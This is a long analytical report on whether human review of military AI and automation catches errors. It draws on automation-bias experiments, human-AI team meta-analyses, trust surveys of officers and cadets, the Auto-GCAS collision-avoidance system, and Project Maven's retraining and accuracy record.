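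All the students were warned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, half of them worked with an aid that was always right. For the other half, the aid missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

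Students who had seen the aid miss faults in practice looked at the readings about 19 times a minute while nothing seemed to be wrong, compared with 14 for students who had only received a warning. When the aid missed the tenth fault, roughly eight out of ten students who had only received a warning (80%) failed to notice in time, compared with two out of eleven (18%) in the other group. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant.

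The gap had almost disappeared by the thirteenth fault, which 22% of the group that had only received the warning missed, compared with 18% of the other group. The untrained students had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training. Exposure to failures in training is still valuable, because people can learn that lesson in a simulator instead of in service, where the first failure might be an undetected missile or the shooting down of an airliner.

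The training did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. On the fourteenth fault, 74% carried out the wrong repair, with similar rates in both groups. Most of them had not checked every reading they needed to judge the diagnosis. But one in five had opened all the relevant readings, which were enough to prove the aid wrong, and followed it anyway. A rule that requires reviewers to open the full file would not help people who make this kind of error.

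An earlier experiment by the same laboratory showed the opposite pattern. Trainees who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. The table compares these results with those of Skitka's experiment with pairs, in which students received the usual instructions, orders to verify everything, or a lesson on automation bias and how to avoid it.

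| Training | Problems the aid did not announce | The aid's wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to verify everything (Skitka) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | No significant change | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6 |
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Misses at the first failure fell from 80% to 18% | No change |
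| Practice with wrong diagnoses (earlier experiment) | No extra monitoring | Trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly |

Skitka's lesson led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than two in five. Skitka's figures also do not show whether the students became more likely to ignore correct instructions.

The Army's decision to add situations like those of 2003 to Patriot training makes sense given these results, but it may protect crews mainly against those situations. For broader protection, a course would have to include missed threats, false tracks and wrong classifications, and be updated as the software changed. The Berlin researchers and Skitka also tested people in the same session as the training, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts for months, as it would have to on a deployment. TADMUS, the Navy's training programme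 after the Vincennes, left that uncertain too.

### Comparing the pair with the machine alone

The students in Skitka's earlier study scored barely higher than their aid would have scored alone, so judging a human check also requires knowing how the machine performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 results.

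To combine results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive g means the person and the AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
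| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two did better alone than they did together. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. In the same experiment, the AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time, while people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, whereas people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

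If they are right, two of the usual remedies, human review and retraining, work against each other. Review improves the results of a targeting model that performs worse than its reviewers. But if retraining makes the model better than they are, letting them make the final decision may lower overall accuracy. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how militaries describe their decision-support systems.

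Human review can lower overall accuracy without increasing wrong strikes, because overall accuracy counts a blocked valid target and a strike on a school as one error each. A reviewer who can only reject proposals can't add a wrong strike to the list, however poor their judgement, and can save lives even if they also block many valid targets. The danger is in how others respond to the review. For example, commanders may accept a longer and less reliable list because they expect a reviewer to remove the errors.

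The results also came almost entirely from experiments in which the person and the AI each made the complete decision. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance, and those showed a gain that was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

Newer AI has not changed the main result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 26, 2026, the agents had drawn 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Unlike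 in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

These patterns could reflect other differences between the experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. Still, in two nearly separate sets of studies covering different kinds of AI, adding a person to a machine that outperformed them usually lowered accuracy.

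### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared its planners with software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second round, held in Las Vegas that August, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people working without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

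According to the Pentagon, the software in the second round was about as accurate as humans after two weeks of development. In one case, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That improvement is a projection, but it supports the idea that engineers can correct a model's errors faster than instructors can retrain a force.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review one tool's answers to a single problem. In practice, software would have to filter the list first, and the officer would check only what remained.

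Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force concluded from the experiments that the machines were faster, but he told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure their plans were viable. The same article noted that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. A planner will notice an order to send tanks on an air mission, but could more easily miss that an aircraft will run out of fuel ten minutes short of its base.

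The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in the third round, in September 2025, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. The systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

The comparison favours the machines in two ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. And Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) noted that Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario, which involved several services at once. Planners might do much better on a familiar problem. But war also produces unfamiliar problems, and there was little time to prepare the software either.

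A contest between two planners does not measure how well one can check the other. People who make valid plans less than half the time may still recognise a bad one. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest caution, though, because human judgement usually lowered performance when the AI was better at the task than the person. With 97% of the AI's plans valid, a reviewer would also be looking for errors in only three plans out of a hundred, and people are poor at finding rare things. An experiment that planted faulty plans among good ones and counted how many of them officers caught would be far more informative than another planning contest.

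### Early and late human judgement

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that the moment before firing is the worst time to rely on a person. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van that could be carrying explosives or a family. They must judge which it is from the van's movements, the time of day and how near it is to known threats.

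Santoro reasons that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. Whoever decides must also weigh the risk of missing a real threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders to set that balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not vary with each operator's nerves. People would still watch the system for signs of general failure, but they would not second-guess individual targets.

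One objection is that combat is too varied for any model to have learned it. Santoro replies that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data will probably defeat one exhausted person as well. But a person and a model can fail on different cases, and the person's check is useful wherever they do. A person who doesn't understand a scene can also wait or ask somebody, although designers could make a model hold fire when it is uncertain.

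In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues the opposite from experience. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by flagging contradictions in the reports, but still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and telling these apart requires inferring intentions, a kind of judgement Ramos says AI does not make. Autonomous weapons may suit the open ocean or high altitude, where there is less to confuse them.

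Ramos's own story fits Santoro's argument at least as well, because an experienced leader with every available source made the final decision and got it wrong. Resting the case on what AI cannot do is also risky, since that keeps changing.

The better reply to Santoro is that a late check can add something if the person has separate information and time to use it. Santoro's essay rejects late overrides by a person who is under extreme time pressure and has "no more information than the system itself possesses." The Patriot crews in 2003 were in that position, but someone reviewing a strike planned over several days on a fixed building could telephone a person who knows the area or order a new photograph. The crew of the Sides also had separate information in the Gulf in 1988, when they judged the same aircraft harmless from their own radar. Skitka's students are a warning that people may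 have both the information and the time and still follow the machine, so the procedure has to require them to check the information.

Santoro's alternative also depends on human vigilance. People who watch for a general failure are doing the job Bainbridge thought people did badly, and they need several errors before a pattern appears. Suppose 2% of a system's targets are normally wrong and the rate doubles to 4%. Monitors should then expect four errors in the next 100 targets instead of two. But four or more errors would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the rate were still 2%, so a careful monitor would want to see more before stopping the system. If nobody is checking individual targets in the meantime, each error means a strike on the wrong people.

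## What makes military users trust an automated system

A human check might raise trust in a system even if it catches few errors. Researchers measure trust either by asking people how much they trust a system or by recording whether they follow its advice. The two methods can give different results. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

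### Advice on friendly and enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment on taking a machine's advice in a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants judged from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds for each.

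In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the description.

People changed 23% of their answers, and did so more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. They were most willing to follow a well-tested human, but preferred the AI if the adviser was still in training. People who had done well during practice generally changed fewer answers.

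Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

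The switching rates alone do not support the last step, because they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. By that measure, the best-informed people were more averse to AI than people who knew nothing. The accuracy rates support the theory better. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background used the algorithm's advice accurately about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

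If the curve is real, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers more prone to automation bias by moving them from the bottom of the index to the middle. But the experiment compared people who already differed on the index and did not train anyone, so this possibility is only a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

The description of the adviser's testing had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general and a much larger effect on people whose trust was above the median. A military that retrains a model and announces good test results may therefore reassure mainly people already inclined to use it.

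### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

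The cadets were more careful than the civilians, changing 14% of their answers after receiving advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. The opposite result was also plausible. Military training might make officers more careful, but preparing for a fast war might make them more willing to hand decisions to a machine.

To measure automation bias, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Both figures understate the problem because they appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups.

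Even those rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the later rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer about one time in nine, and civilians about one time in three. These are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested than when told it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It is the right habit if the description is true, but here the description was meaningless, and the cadets had no way to know that. An officer with the same habit would rely too much on any system whose developers exaggerated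 their tests.

Both groups answered questions about AI in general. The cadets were more enthusiastic about its benefits but also more worried about its dangers. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
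| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

When the researchers combined the answers into a single trust score, the cadets scored slightly higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. Using the score to predict which group would rely too much on AI would therefore have given the wrong answer.

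The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and concludes that the cadets' training had not made them readier to accept good advice. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers counted aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. The totals suggest that this included participants who already agreed with the AI. The advice should have been correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion. Cadets who were right three-quarters of the time during practice cannot have needed correcting in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

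### Did training make the difference?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and chose "The Human and the Machine" as its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One (2026) reported that this and other efforts "seemed to work," but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that these efforts worked.

The researchers did not decide who received training. West Point selects its students, and they differed from the civilians in many other ways. Of the cadets, 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians, and 59% studied science or engineering, compared with 36%. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI chatbots familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend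 on knowing about technology. But people who have seen a chatbot invent facts may judge any AI's advice differently.

Ability at the task could also explain part of the result. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system, even if the researchers have secretly made that advice worthless. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

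The same analysis is evidence against AI education as the explanation. When it accounted for whether someone was a cadet, their background in AI did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Something else about West Point, such as how it selects students or its general military training, may have mattered more.

A better test would randomly assign some cadets to take the AI course first and compare them with those still waiting to take it. It should also include officers who have used a targeting system for years. The cadets saw still pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes. They could not make errors of omission, because they always received advice before they had a chance to change an answer.

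### Overtrust in simulated decisions to kill

An experiment with higher simulated stakes produced much more automation bias. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed people a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. Before the trial, the researchers showed participants pictures of the harm drone strikes do to civilians and urged them to take the task seriously.

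After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could reconsider. Participants usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from around 70% to little better than chance. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no measurable difference, although participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

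A person made every decision to kill in this experiment, and the extra chance to reconsider made the decisions worse. Holbrook's participants were students and online volunteers, so the results may not apply to soldiers. They also had only their memory of a brief image, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide in the easier rounds. An analyst with a blurred image is closer to Holbrook's participants, and has little evidence for checking a machine's confident answer.

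High stakes can also make people less willing to trust a machine. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a study that found strong evidence of algorithm aversion in military decisions, especially when collateral damage might be high. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and encouraged people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Whether someone trusts a machine too much or too little seems to depend heavily on the situation, so a single measure of "soldiers' trust in AI" would be of little use.

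### Officers' views of human oversight

Surveys can test more directly whether human control raises trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals. Lushenko's earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses.

Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it and how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects trust while the others also vary. The table shows some of the effects on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

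| Change in the imagined technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of making strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |

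The officers trusted a system more when humans shared control of it (an average of 0.68) than when it was fully autonomous (0.59), and autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. But adding human control raised trust only up to a point, since the officers also gave lower ratings to AI that people operated manually.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust more than three times as much as whether the system was autonomous or under shared control. An added check that does not prevent deadly errors could therefore affect these officers' trust much less than the next disaster would. But officers in the survey read the number of deaths in the description. In real life they have to judge a system before knowing what it will do, so human control may matter more as a sign that it will behave well.

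Some of this trust had little to do with how well the technology worked. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," one officer wrote. Officers who favoured congressional approval for using AI also tended to trust it more, though the evidence for this was weak. Lushenko suggests that approval from politicians may help shield commanders from blame. A second signature on a strike might appeal to officers for the same reason.

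In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. This is a reason not to assume that young officers in general will be demanding reviewers, though it does not contradict the West Point results, which compared cadets with civilians and measured what participants did with advice.

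Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, also warned that officers may endorse systems they do not trust. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko attributed this to military culture, which he said teaches senior officers to support such systems because their leaders believe AI will change warfare and keep the United States ahead of its enemies. If so, a military's decision to adopt a system, or to return it to service after an accident, is poor evidence that its officers trust it.

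Lushenko's surveys also cannot show whether the officers' trust was deserved. The officers rated technologies that did not exist, so nobody could compare their trust with a real error rate.

### Control and acceptance

Experiments outside the military have tested whether people accept a machine's judgement more readily when they can change it. In the best known, by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018), participants predicted how well students had done on a standardised test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

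Only about half of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust them. Raising the limit on adjustments from two points to ten made little difference. A two-point adjustment can hardly correct an average error of 17.5 points, so people seemed to want some control more than the power to correct the model. Those who could adjust predictions were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

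Participants with this small amount of control made better predictions because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than they were. With a worse model, the same control would have led more people to accept worse predictions. A commander who can reorder a list of targets, or remove a few, may similarly become more willing to accept the rest.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an even clearer case from earlier research. When people could adjust how software weighed different factors in recommending academic papers, they rated the same recommendations as more relevant and tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment.

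But giving people more control does not always increase their trust. In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues reported three experiments in which people gave feedback to an AI system. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which software had tried to find human faces. Some only marked whether the software was right, while others also corrected its mistakes by drawing or deleting boxes. The researchers told half of the participants that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly updated itself. The system never changed, and it was right 80% of the time in every round.

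Participants who corrected the boxes perceived a larger decline in the system's performance over time than the others did. The paper's abstract says that giving such feedback lowered trust. The group's 2020 study found this, but in the new experiment the difference in trust was not statistically significant. Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable.

Believing that the system was learning from their feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in it or on how accurate they thought it was. This is a rare test of whether news of retraining reassures users, separately from any real improvement. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, and people might respond differently to an announcement from their own commanders. Participants were also only moderately convinced that the system used their feedback correctly, rating this 4.7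 out of 7 on average.

The other two experiments used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the software's decisions, and others both corrected its decisions and chose better words. Neither kind of feedback significantly changed people's trust. People in every group thought the software was becoming more accurate, though it was not.

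Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the type of feedback explains the different results. Correcting software about whether a picture contains a face draws attention to its failures, because the answer is a matter of fact. Choosing the words that best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so changing the software's choices may feel more like adapting it to one's own preferences. However, the researchers did not vary subjectivity on its own, and the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether the software explained its decisions.

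Different kinds of human control over a targeting system may affect trust differently. A commander who sets how cautious the system should be is adjusting it to suit a preference, while an analyst who rejects wrong targets all day is correcting factual mistakes and may come to trust the system less. That lower trust could be justified, since the analyst has seen more of the system's mistakes than the commander has.

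### A system that takes control from the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) reduced deaths and gained pilots' trust by taking control away from them. It stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious after a hard turn drains the blood from their brain. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, such crashes accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

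Older systems warned the pilot and relied on them to respond. This kept a human in the loop, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argued that reducing accidents much further would require a system that could also fly the aircraft out of danger and then return control to the pilot.

Auto-GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery at that moment, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. The system does nothing as long as the recovery would clear the ground by at least a small margin. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the margin shrinks. When they meet, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and hands back control. The pilot can override it.

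The timing of the system's interventions was critical for trust. Combat pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a system that intervened early would have interrupted them constantly. The designers made it wait until a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. They ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, so they accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes to avoid false alarms. The test pilots who worked with the system trusted it partly because it rarely intervened without need, and partly because it recovered the aircraft much as they would have. Training that demonstrated its reliability also helped.

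The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In the last two months of that year, two other F-16 pilots died in the kind of crash Auto-GCAS was designed to prevent. By the early 2020s, the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one case, it began to recover an F-16 whose pilot had passed out, and the pilot woke up in time to help pull the aircraft out of its dive.

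Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who studied pilots' reactions, said that they initially "did not really like" a system that took full control of their aircraft, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*. He contrasted the system with a design that had annoyed people by getting in their way and not sharing their intentions.

While the system was being developed, engineering professor Nhut Ho led a study from 2012 to 2014 of how culture and organisation affected trust in it (Wright-Patterson AFB, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). After the Air Force began using the system, Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and what stories they had heard about it (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). In the first year of this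 second study, pilots generally accepted and trusted the system. Interviews cannot show how much each influence mattered, but the pilots' initial reluctance did not prevent them from accepting a system that could take control.

Auto-GCAS also works as an independent check on the pilot. It relies on navigation data and a terrain map, so it still works when the pilot is dizzy or unconscious.

We can't conclude from Auto-GCAS that soldiers would come to trust an autonomous targeting system in the same way. Pilots always want to avoid hitting the ground, and terrain doesn't move or disguise itself as a target can. Auto-GCAS acts only in the last moments before a crash, when failing to act may be fatal. Its false alarms usually just interrupt a manoeuvre, while a false alarm from a targeting system can kill civilians.

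Pilots also find out quickly how well Auto-GCAS performs. They notice every unnecessary intervention, and they hear about colleagues it has saved. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had come to trust their system mainly through drills. An analyst who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside, and so has much less chance to find out when the targeting system can be trusted.

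## Retraining Project Maven's image-recognition models

Project Maven is the Pentagon's effort to use AI to recognise people, vehicles and weapons in drone and satellite images. Engineers have retrained its models repeatedly since 2017, so it offers a test of whether retraining reduces deadly errors.

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran it until late 2021. Much of what the public knows about those years comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) praised its neutrality but noted that military leaders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. Other reviews and interviews repeat the same reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

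Google supplied some of the first models, but declined to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines the models' detections with other intelligence and helps officers choose a weapon for each target. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supplied the models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the map from the models, which matters here because improving the map does not make a model better at recognising a tank. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and US forces relied on it in the 2026 war with Iran.

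### How the models work and how engineers retrain them

An image-recognition model draws boxes on a picture and gives each one a label, such as "vehicle", and a score for how well the pixels match that label. The analyst sees only boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold shows the analyst more real objects but also more false alarms.

To build such a model, engineers collect footage and have people draw and label the correct boxes. A training program then adjusts the model until its boxes match the human ones as closely as possible. The engineers test the model on images not used in training, install it for users and collect their corrections. Retraining repeats the process with new or corrected images.

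Maven had trouble at several of these steps. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone video but couldn't use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed forces labelled images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them. The team then hired companies, with varying success. Labelling is still difficult enough that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Training one model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Testing was also hard because the team had no measure of how well people did the same job.

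### The first deployments

In December 2017, the team installed its models at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Maven reached Iraq and Syria the same month, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars. Manson said in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not upset many people.

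The first models labelled some clouds as flying school buses. They also processed each video frame separately, so a label could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. The flickering labels distracted the analysts, and the special operators disconnected the software.

Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how they used the software. One question was whether to mark an object with a box or a blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. The analysts gradually started using the software again. During a live raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed, which impressed even sceptics on the Maven team. But Kraus writes that more than half of the detections were still wrong.

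Users came back to Maven before it was accurate, after personal help, a better display and one memorable success, so growing use of a model is weak evidence that retraining has improved it. Their trust may still have been reasonable, because an analyst can easily ignore a false detection and one good find may make up for many of them.

### Retraining for the Philippines and Ukraine

Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. In Afghanistan, its models misidentified trees as people and rocks as buildings, but they improved, and some eventually reached a 70% success rate. When the team used them in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, the rate fell to 30% or lower.

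The same thing happened when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The models could not recognise objects in snow or tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Maven team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked the companies to retrain the models. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said some of this retraining happened overnight. She told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up".

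This is the clearest reported gain from retraining in Maven's history, but Manson gave no final score in either interview. By May 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, and on its busiest day it sent 267. That number resulted from more imagery, more staff and better software as well as better models. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, its models still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed.

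Ukraine also shows that engineers can't retrain a model for new conditions until they have images of those conditions. The training itself may take a night, but collecting and labelling the images takes longer, and an army most needs the model to work in the opening days of a war. An analyst who has learned to rely on the model in the desert may also keep relying on it in snow before it has been retrained.

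One remedy is to collect images in advance. In 2023, Maven began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even with this data, Manson said, accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be." A splash of seawater on a boat's only camera could interrupt the tracking.

### The 60% and 84% figures

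The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. As *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarised it, Maven correctly identified objects in about 60% of cases in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. According to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%.

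These numbers are out of date, because image recognition has improved since 2024 and engineers have had more than two years to retrain the models. The newer figures in CSIS's account measure speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality," but it gives no error rates to support this. The smaller cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

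In the 2024 figures, the analysts were more accurate than the model, so Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that human review was useful at the time. If retraining has since lifted the models above the analysts' 84%, that advantage may have disappeared. Testing the model, the analysts and the two together on the same images would show whether it has.

A detection rate such as 60% is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a model searches 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks. If it finds 60% of them, it marks 30 real tanks. At ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, it also produces 1,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its detections are right. The two rates come from different tests, so this example illustrates the problem but does not estimate Maven's performance. If retraining raised the detection rate to 80% without changing the false-alarm rate, the model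 would find ten more tanks, but analysts would still have 1,000 false alarms.

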